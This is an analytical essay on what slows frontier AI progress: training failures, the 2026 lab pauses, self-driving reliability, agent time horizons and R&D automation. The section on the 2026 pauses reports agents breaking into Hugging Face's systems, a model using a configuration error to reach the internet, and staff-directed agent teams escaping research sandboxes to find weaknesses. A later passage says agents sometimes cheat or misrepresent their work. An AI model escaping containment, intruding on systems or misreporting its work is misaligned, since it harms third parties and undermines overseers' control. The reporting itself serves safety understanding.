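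GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people, but by then OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4 with far fewer than it had originally needed. Work that is exhausting at a new scale becomes fairly routine a generation later, and the difficulty moves to the next scale. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in the talk that another tenfold increase would need better fault tolerance, and that he wanted the network to work around its own failures without exposing them to the training software. OpenAI has since developed a new kind of network called MRC and published the design. In OpenAI Podcast's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network*, an OpenAI engineer says MRC lets people "not worry about their jobs failing", though he is describing his own company's work.

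Failures are a little less disruptive in reinforcement learning. Many of the machines run copies of the model that attempt tasks, and if one of these machines fails, the software can move its work elsewhere without stopping the others. Only a failure in the part that adjusts the model forces a general restart. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the newest record of such failures, covers 99 of them in a large reinforcement learning run. Software resolved 89 without help. Some had very ordinary causes. One job crashed because its login credentials expired mid-run, and others hung because a bug in the communication software hid the failure of a network card. The report doesn't give the time lost, and the ten failures that software couldn't resolve may account for more of it than the other 89 combined.

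Recovery should still get easier. *Leto* (2026) notes that many failures stop a program without damaging the chip it runs on. Restarting on the same machines solved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. *Leto* predicts that such failures will become more common as hardware gets better at containing errors.

### Power, grid connections and memory chips

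Some delays have little to do with neglected work. Only a handful of companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and new factories take years to build. A data centre may also have to wait for power stations, transformers and transmission lines. An AI laboratory could not shorten either wait by putting more effort into routine engineering, because both come from a shortage of supply. The wait for a grid connection is partly due to equipment and partly due to the backlog of studies that grid operators must do before they connect a large new customer. Those studies are tedious, but an AI developer cannot do them itself.

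Developers do have to manage the power they already have. When tens of thousands of GPUs pause together to save a checkpoint, a data centre's demand can change by tens of megawatts at once. Meta said these swings strained the grid when it trained Llama 3, and it expected the problem to continue with larger models.

### The pauses of 2026

In the best-known interruptions to training in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work, in most cases because models had got out of the closed systems where the companies were training or testing them. None of these interruptions had to do with broken chips.

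In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models in research clusters where they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. Engineers soon restored restricted code execution, then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI said the new security standards had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

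On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had reached real computer systems during security tests because an outside supplier had set up the test environment wrongly. According to OODAloop, the company paused outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and shut down its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring tools.

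Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had already begun moving staff in early April. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which took priority over research where necessary. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, add that the company put some pre-training researchers on safeguards and stopped work on new features.

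OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models for 11 days, until 1 October. During the pause, its staff had teams of AI agents try to escape from the research environments. The agents found several ways out, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it fixed the weaknesses they found.

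One of these weaknesses was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the mistake in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous. But they hadn't released a new version, so users kept running the faulty one.

The longest pause began in November. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, staff are meanwhile setting up separate clusters that make it harder to steal a model, replacing software from outside suppliers, and improving training environments and data. They have found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in the company's systems. Dozens of technical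 staff had already moved to this kind of work, mostly from the teams that train and run models, and over 100 more are following.

### Neglected engineering or a safety decision

OpenAI and Anthropic had the chips, data and staff to continue training, but they decided that the risk was too high. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, took this view in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), describing pacing as laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to.

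Once the companies had set a standard, though, how long they had to wait depended largely on how much engineering was left. Most of that work was tedious: checking each workload, cutting off unnecessary internet access, removing old permissions and testing the result. Much of it could have been done earlier, and a correctly configured test would have prevented Anthropic's July incidents. The companies paused over the summer for safety reasons, but they had to do so because they had neglected this engineering.

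The November delay is harder to attribute to neglect. Amodei says no incident or suspected incident prompted it. Anthropic wanted better security for its models, which mostly takes labour, and better alignment, meaning that a model behaves as people intend. Better alignment may need new research, which extra engineers cannot finish on a schedule.

Whatever their cause, the pauses have been short. OpenAI's two interruptions to reinforcement learning add up to 25 days. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, 25 days is about a fifth of a doubling and six weeks is about a third. The real losses were probably smaller, because other research continued. METR, which tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's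 *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Some of the new safeguards will continue to require time or money. OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it checks. If that share stays the same, the monitoring delays progress without reducing its rate. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in its own research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If a new model arrived every four months and all research had to wait for it, this would slow progress by about a tenth. Researchers can keep using the previous model, so the slowdown should be smaller.

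The pauses would add up to a lasting slowdown if each generation of models needed much more security work than the last. Anthropic warns investors in its IPO filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). That risk gives the company a reason to finish the security work quickly or to lower the standard. For now, Amodei says Anthropic will extend the current delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

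## How long does it take to make a working system reliable?

After a training run, the developer has a model that does many things well most of the time. Making it reliable enough to work unsupervised takes reliability schlep, the slow removal of rare failures. Forecasters who expect this to take years usually point to self-driving cars. A truck could drive itself on roads in 1986, but forty years later driverless cars cover only a tiny share of the miles driven in America.

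### Self-driving cars since 1986

The 1986 truck came from Carnegie Mellon University. In 1995 a later vehicle from the university steered itself for about 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while a researcher worked the pedals and took the wheel for the other fifty miles or so. In 2004 the American military's research agency offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert on its own, and the best entry got stuck after about seven. Engineers still needed better sensors and better ways of recognising what the sensors picked up, so tedious work was probably not the main obstacle in those years.

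By about 2014, self-driving looked nearly solved. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in October 2025 about an early ride around Palo Alto in a car from Google's project, now called Waymo. He said the car drove perfectly and that he thought at the time the product was very close.

People in charge of building self-driving cars also underestimated how long it would take. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said ordinary people would be able to use a self-driving car within five years. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road a year later. Waymo did not open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020, and then only in the suburbs of Phoenix. Uber sold its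 self-driving division that year. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024, a year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

Waymo has since grown quickly, though not smoothly. It had about 4,000 cars in autumn 2026 and gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* relays a report that the company wants five times as many cars within 14 months. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports that rides in California fell in the summer, when Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, then reached a record of about 357,000 a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

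The cars' reliability depends on what counts as a failure. The table's first two rows use the California regulator's data for July to September 2026, as reported by Hubbard. The other two use Waymo's own figures for 271 million driverless miles in five cities up to June.

| Event | Waymo | Human drivers in the same areas |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for help from remote staff | every 200 miles | does not apply |
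| Any contact, however minor | every 170,000 miles | no comparable figure |
| Crash with a reported injury | every 1.5 million miles | every 270,000 miles |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | every 90 million miles | every 5 million miles |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo chose the comparison method, which leaves out freeways, but the method uses crash reports that anyone can download and adjusts for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

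IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, also provides an independent check. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted only the kinds of crashes that people usually report to the police. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. The difference varied a lot by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small.

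Nobody can yet say how Waymo's rate of fatal crashes compares with that of human drivers. American drivers have a fatal crash a little more than once every 100 million miles, so they would average only about three in the 271 million miles Waymo has covered. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company does not have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, complains that such totals serve as publicity and play down odd failures and traffic jams, according to Infobae.

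### The march of nines

Karpathy explains the wait as a "march of nines." A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine. Reaching 99% adds a second and 99.9% a third, and he thinks each nine takes about the same amount of work. He guessed that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or about two years for each.

If Karpathy is right that each nine takes equal work, engineers remove nine-tenths of the remaining failures every couple of years. Progress is steady, but for most of a decade, a customer who needs five nines (99.999% reliability) sees a product that is almost ready. The evidence for equal work per nine is thin, though. Karpathy offered it as an impression and said he did not know exactly how many nines his team had gained.

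He also told Patel that self-driving was nowhere near done. He said Waymo's cars were few and uneconomical, and he suspected that people in remote centres helped them more than passengers realised. The California figures partly support him, with about four stops for remote help per 100 rides. In the same months, the cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger, which is expensive however well they drive.

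Karpathy's experience at Tesla also shaped his view that useful AI agents would take about a decade. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, points out that Karpathy meant an agent something like an employee or intern whom a company would hire. In January 2026, Karpathy wrote that agents had gone from doing about 20% of his coding in November to 80% in December. He was still reading and correcting their work, so this does not contradict his estimate for an agent that can work like an employee, but the change was much faster than "a decade" suggests.

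In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a slightly different lesson from self-driving, putting more weight on how slowly a developer can gather experience when mistakes are dangerous. A car company finds rare failures by driving, but it can safely drive only where its cars already do fairly well, so it has to expand gradually. More engineers would not speed this up much. Chatbot developers can gather experience faster, because millions of people can try a new version in its first week and most of its mistakes hurt nobody.

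### How small errors add up

Another reason agents need high reliability is that long tasks have many steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the task fails when any step fails, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
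| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right would fail most tasks of 100 steps. To keep the same chance of success on a task ten times as long, it would have to cut its error rate per step to about a tenth, from 1% to 0.1%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to the time horizons that METR measures. METR gave AI agents 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and recorded how long people needed for the same tasks. It then fitted a curve to find the length at which each agent succeeds half of the time. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in minutes of human work. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

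S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, which is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one day has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the formula:

Tₚ = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5.

For p = 0.8 this gives 0.322, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given how noisy the measurements were.

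The formula fits a later model much worse. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite of tasks. It put the model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, whereas Ord's formula would have given 93 minutes. Between those two Claude models, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold while the 80% horizon less than doubled. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was very uncertain, with a 95% range from under two hours to over twenty, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, anyone who followed only the 50% figure that year would have overestimated what the models could do reliably.

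### Why the gap is wider than the formula predicts

Tasks that take a person equally long are not equally hard for an AI, and Ord noted in 2025 that this could distort the curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the rest, with a constant failure rate within each group. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at a task length of 21 minutes, mostly because it has started to fail the hard tasks. It falls to 50% only at 118 minutes, when the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks but still completes nearly all the easy ones. The ratio of these two lengths is 0.18, well below the 0.322 that a single constant failure rate would give, even though the agent's failure rate doesn't change during any task.

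The other explanation is that agents fail more often early in a task than later on. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change, and found that the rate fell as a task went on. This persuaded Ord to abandon his first hypothesis, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepts that agents probably have no fixed half-life.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that Ord should not have been persuaded, because METR's curve cannot distinguish these explanations. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce exactly the same curve as a failure rate that falls within each task. Zhao proposes using repeated runs to compare the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time with the length at which it succeeds twice in a row half the time. If the failure rate within a task is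 constant, the second length should be half the first. It should be less than half if the rate falls as the task goes on, and more than half if the rate rises.

In METR's public data, Zhao finds no model for which the evidence clearly favours a falling rate. For the five leading models in the older release, the evidence favours a rising rate. The result for the newer release depends on how METR obtained the human times. All of these findings rely on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, such as that two tasks of different lengths behave like a shorter and a longer piece of the same work.

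How consistently agents fail may be the most useful fact in this debate for engineers. According to an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites, when an agent attempted the same METR task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent. Many failures are therefore more like gaps in what the model can do than random slips. Retrying often won't help with a gap, but someone can find it and write training tasks for it, and developers already pay for this kind of data work.

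### How long another nine takes

Ord's formula also gives the wait for higher reliability. If an agent can complete tasks of some length half of the time today, its 50% horizon has to grow about 69-fold before it completes them 99% of the time. Beyond that, each further nine needs a horizon ten times longer. Ten is 2^3.32, so each nine takes 3.32 doublings:

| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Wait if horizons double every 7 months | Wait if they double every 4 months |
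|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 43 months | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 66 months | 38 months |

Ord used the seven-month doubling time that METR had measured by early 2025, and concluded that each additional nine of reliability would take about two years. With the newer doubling time of four months, it would take about 13 months. The figures in the four-month column come from applying his formula, and neither Ord nor METR has offered them as a forecast.

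The wider gap measured between Claude Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% time horizons implies a longer wait for each further nine of reliability. METR's curve has a different shape from Ord's. If it passes through 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, each further nine requires a horizon about 50 times longer, which would take 23 months at four months per doubling. By Ord's formula, Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of about four minutes 99% of the time, while METR's curve puts the figure at about seven seconds.

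Neither number is very reliable, since both come from extending a curve far beyond the success rates that METR can measure with its tasks. A tester who wants to be 95% sure that an agent fails less than 1% of the time needs about 300 independent attempts without a failure, and about 3,000 for a failure rate below 0.1%. METR has only around 200 tasks, spread over all lengths. These tasks are also easier in some ways than ordinary work, because software can score all of them, the agent does not have to deal with other agents, and it has few limits on its resources. Forecasts that extrapolate these horizons have the same weaknesses.

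On either curve, reliability would rise steadily for as long as horizons keep doubling, with each additional nine taking a year or two. Progress would stall only if the doubling ended, for instance because developers could no longer produce enough good training tasks. The calculation cannot rule that out, because it starts from the assumption that the trend continues.

### Measuring reliability directly

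Researchers have begun to test reliability separately from ability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with colleagues, takes its standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It tests whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, handles small changes such as a reworded instruction, and can predict its own errors. It also measures how much harm the agent's failures do. The researchers ran 14 models on two sets of agent tasks and found that newer models were much more capable than older ones but only slightly more reliable.

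A model can improve its average score while staying unreliable because the average doesn't show which attempts succeed. Suppose one agent completes the same seven tasks out of ten every time, and another has a 70% chance on each of the ten. Both average 70%, but a user can learn which tasks to give the first, while the second would complete any given task five times in a row only 17% of the time. METR's data suggest that current agents are more like the first. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, again described by Zhao, found that the task length at which four attempts in a row all succeed half of the time was about 2.4 times shorter than the length for a single attempt. A constant failure rate would make it four times shorter.

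Harm is harder to measure than consistency because very few failures cause most of it. A test of a few hundred tasks may include no catastrophic failures, much as Waymo's 271 million miles include too few deaths to judge its fatality rate. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic, and recommends examining everything an agent does as well as its final answer. It also warns that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of tasks or judge.

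### Code that passes its tests

Programming provides the clearest measurements of the gap between passing a test and producing work that people accept. METR (2026) examined solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects that counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. Four experienced maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 contributions by AI agents to three widely used Python projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and judged whether they would merge each one into the project.

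Maintainers would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the tests. Because maintainers do not always agree about human work either, the researchers had them review the original human-written solutions and adjusted for how often they rejected those. After this adjustment, the share of contributions that maintainers would accept was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, according to daily.dev. Some rejected contributions were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not properly solve the problem.

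The gap exists partly because the agents could not revise their work after comments from the maintainer, as human contributors usually can. METR therefore does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and later ones are considerably better at programming. The researchers found weaker evidence that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores.

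Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that tests taken from public projects are often too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change and they fail other solutions that are just as good. Even with better tests, a developer training a model to write acceptable code would have to pay experienced programmers to judge qualities that no test covers.

### Mistakes that software can survive

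The main objection to comparing AI agents with cars is that most office and software work tolerates mistakes that driving does not. Patel raised this with Karpathy, citing a figure of one human driving mistake every 400,000 miles, or about every seven years. A company could sell a coding agent long before it went seven years without a mistake.

Simple arithmetic supports Patel. Suppose a job takes a person t hours and checking an agent's attempt takes r hours. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person does the job after any failure, the person's expected time is r + (1 − p)t. This is less than t whenever p is greater than r/t. For a four-hour job that takes half an hour to check, an agent saves time on average if it succeeds more than one time in eight. This doesn't work for a passenger in a self-driving car, because a driving error can cause a crash before anyone can check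 it.

Checks during the agent's work also help. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a test catches nine out of ten errors so that the agent can correct them, the effective success rate per step is about 99.9%. The chance of completing 100 steps then rises from 37% to 90%. Developers can get this improvement without changing the model. They gain less when the agent keeps making the same mistake, as METR's repeated runs suggest it often does, or when the test misses problems a maintainer would notice.

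Patel also argued that self-driving engineers had to spend years teaching cars to recognise objects and cope with unfamiliar situations, while language models already have much of this common sense. Putting an agent into a new profession might then be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy was not sure how much of this common sense the models really have without extra engineering, but he agreed that software is far easier to change and copy than anything physical, so companies should adopt it faster.

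He did not accept that bugs are generally tolerable in software. A person writing a small program for fun can put up with them, but a mistake in a program that millions use may expose all of their personal data, and he thought the possible damage was almost unlimited. The events of 2026 fit his view. A laboratory that uses agents for research can discard a failed experiment with little loss and can make progress with agents that fail half of the time, but OpenAI could not undo its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

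## Can AI systems do the tedious work themselves?

A laboratory that can discard failed attempts can also assign its own tedious work to AI agents. This work is often repetitive, and the people who need it done can usually describe it, so AI may take over such tasks well before it can decide what to research. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has predicted this. If he is right, a shortage of patient engineers should last only until models are good enough to replace them.

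Agents would also weaken the bottleneck argument. In the earlier CES example, a shortage of checked training tasks put a ceiling on progress that more compute could not raise. If a laboratory's agents can write and check such tasks, it can use compute to produce more of them, so buying more chips raises the ceiling.

OpenAI's researchers already use AI agents heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of coding agents in mid-August at more than $600 a day, at the prices customers pay. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. For every eight-hour day the research staff worked, their agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days. How much tedious human work this replaces depends on the job, and the evidence is much better for programming than for data work.

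### Writing and debugging code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Other programs generated some of the rest, so people probably typed less than a fifth. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic collected all these figures itself, and it calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

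Anthropic also had a Claude model judge whether coding sessions succeeded without a person having to correct the agent. For the most open-ended problems, the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. A judge from the same model family may overlook the same mistakes as the agent, and changes in what staff ask for can also affect the rate. Staff don't fully agree about code quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

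For debugging, the strongest evidence may be that researchers at OpenAI began asking colleagues for help less often. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team dropped the sessions to work on other improvements. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over those questions. Better internal tools could explain part of this, but researchers had also begun using agents much more for technical help.

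The hardest faults still need people. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Anthropic's agent found the flag that was crashing training jobs by testing one setting at a time. An agent has much less to test against when a fault sometimes produces a wrong number without an error message.

### Speeding up training code

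When Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, measures the time and tries again, and each version has to pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

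The possible speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, as Anthropic warns. A program that runs at a sixtieth of the speed the hardware allows could become 52 times faster, but one that already runs at half that speed can only double. Engineers have usually tuned the code for large training runs heavily before an agent works on it, so these numbers do not mean that Anthropic can now train models 52 times faster.

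The comparison between models is more informative, since the models all start with the same code. It shows rapid improvement on a task that has a fixed goal and results that can be measured quickly and checked automatically. The comparison with people covers only a few hours of work, so it can't show how far a team of specialists would get in a month.

### Running experiments

In April 2026 Anthropic published a test of agents on a whole research project, which was to find how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of zero meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached roughly 23% after about a week of work, and the agents reached 97%.

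The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another. They worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as many as the two people had, and used about $18,000 of compute. The result therefore shows how cheaply a laboratory can add hours, not that an agent achieves more per hour than a person. However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

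Agents are less dependable when they have to decide what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It preferred the model's suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. But in another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Always following an agent's advice might therefore replace enough good decisions to cancel out the gains from correcting bad ones.

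OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is based on the company's own measurements. In the same post, OpenAI reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

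An intervention may have taken only two minutes, which is little work for a person overseeing a six-hour job. The figure also covers several months, so it includes older models. But it counts only tasks that ended well, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome its classifier could not determine. Someone also had to notice the agent's mistake and know how to correct it. One researcher can supervise several agents this way, but cannot leave them unattended for a week.

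OpenAI's researchers are running more experiments too. Among those who run any, the number of experiments per person reached its highest level in August 2026, in records that go back to January 2025. The company's supply of compute also grew a lot over that period, so the rise can't be credited to agents alone.

### Building environments and cleaning data

Machines already do most of the work of building training environments for software tasks, because projects such as SWE-rebench and SWE-smith can reuse programmers' existing tests. Legal and medical tasks usually need a scoring guide instead.

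An agent can draft that scoring guide, but then someone has to check it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a tenth of the drafts contain a serious fault. A reviewer who misses one fault in ten would leave faults in 1% of the finished tasks. If the reviewer is the same model that wrote the drafts, and its faults come from a mistaken idea about tax law, it may miss eight in ten and leave faults in 8%. Training would then reinforce the mistaken idea. METR's repeated runs showed that agents tend to fail the same tasks each time, and Chan and colleagues add that agents sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work.

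The market for expert data is probably the best evidence of how much of this work AI has taken over. Developers would have little reason to keep increasing what they pay Mercor for human experts if their own models could write equally good tasks. Cheaper drafting may even have increased demand for experts, because each expert can now correct more drafts. Anthropic also used its delay in pre-training partly to improve its environments and data, so this work still needs attention even at a company whose agents write most of its code.

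Software already does much of the filtering of web text, and agents should also be able to write most of the scripts for converting a company's records into one format. The chatbots Sarah Constantin tried in 2024 were too slow at this, but models have become far better at programming since. People still have to supply any information that the records don't contain.

There is less direct evidence about data work than about code. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work, using a classification from Epoch AI that puts building datasets and writing code in the same phase. Output in every category grew between January and August 2026. OpenAI highlights the growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but does not discuss datasets separately.

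### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tries to cover all of the company's AI research and development. Its R&D Automation Index rates each kind of work on a scale that Epoch AI devised, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any person involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says that AI "leads" the work, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

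Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, including roughly two-thirds of all the work in which people still directed Claude closely. None of it had reached AL5. The company rated the work from Slack messages and other internal documents, so the results depend partly on how it distinguished supervising Claude from directing it.

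The index measures who does the work, so it doesn't directly measure how fast research goes. If the 26% represents about a quarter of the hours people would otherwise have spent, and Claude did that part instantly, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, because work at AL3 also goes faster than it used to. It could also be smaller, because people still have to supervise what Claude leads, and some of the work may be work that nobody would have done before.

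### Why research has sped up less than coding

Anthropic's pace of research has risen much less than its output of code. In April 2026, in the technical report accompanying Mythos Preview, the company put AI's effect "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Most of the gain was in carrying out engineering work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August AI had made research significantly faster, but that Anthropic still did not believe research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

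An eightfold rise in code and a pace that has not doubled can both be right. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from the fact that coding is only part of a researcher's job. Let β be the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and M the factor by which their code output has risen. If AI doesn't help with anything else, a simple economic model gives their total output as

U = M^β

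times what it was. With half the time spent on coding and eight times the code, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This corresponds to an elasticity σ of 1 between code and other work, but Kwa found that the answer barely changes for any σ between 0.5 and 2. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so they would need to code more than eight times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and they would gain a lot of time for other work. If the two are good substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup would produce the same output.

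The model also provides some evidence against a strict bottleneck. If progress depended entirely on the slower half of the job, researchers who put all their saved time into that half could at most double their output there, and they would have no use for more than twice the code. They merged eight times as much, which suggests they found the extra code useful. This assumes they spend their time sensibly, but Kwa points out that some may produce code because working with agents is fun.

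Some of the code may also be padding. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, researchers randomly decided whether open-source programmers could use AI on each job. Ten of the programmers completed jobs under both conditions, and their code was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value. For the last step, from researchers to research as a whole, he uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, which raises the gain in labour to the power 0.55 because experiments also need compute. The right-hand column below applies the same simple formulas to the shorter code:

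| Compared with no AI | New code counted in full | New code assumed to be 1.83 times too long |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 times | 4.4 times |
| Research output per person | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Overall pace of research | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

Both columns end below a doubling. Kwa's best guess is that research output per person rises by a factor of about 2.5, because he expects AI to speed up routine code much more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. In one version of his model, routine code goes 22.6 times faster and high-stakes code only 2.8 times. We would expect this gap if AI takes over tedious work first. The analysis is Kwa's opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

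Staff's own estimates of how much faster they work with AI are not much help. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce around four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) similarly found that a survey in the company's February risk report provided little evidence because of its size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

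In METR's trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but on average it had made them about 20% slower. Random assignment made it possible to measure this error, although the slowdown is weak evidence about the speed of current agents, which are far better. By 2026 so many programmers were unwilling to work without AI that METR could not run a comparable trial, so researchers had lost their best method of measuring the effect when the effect had become large.

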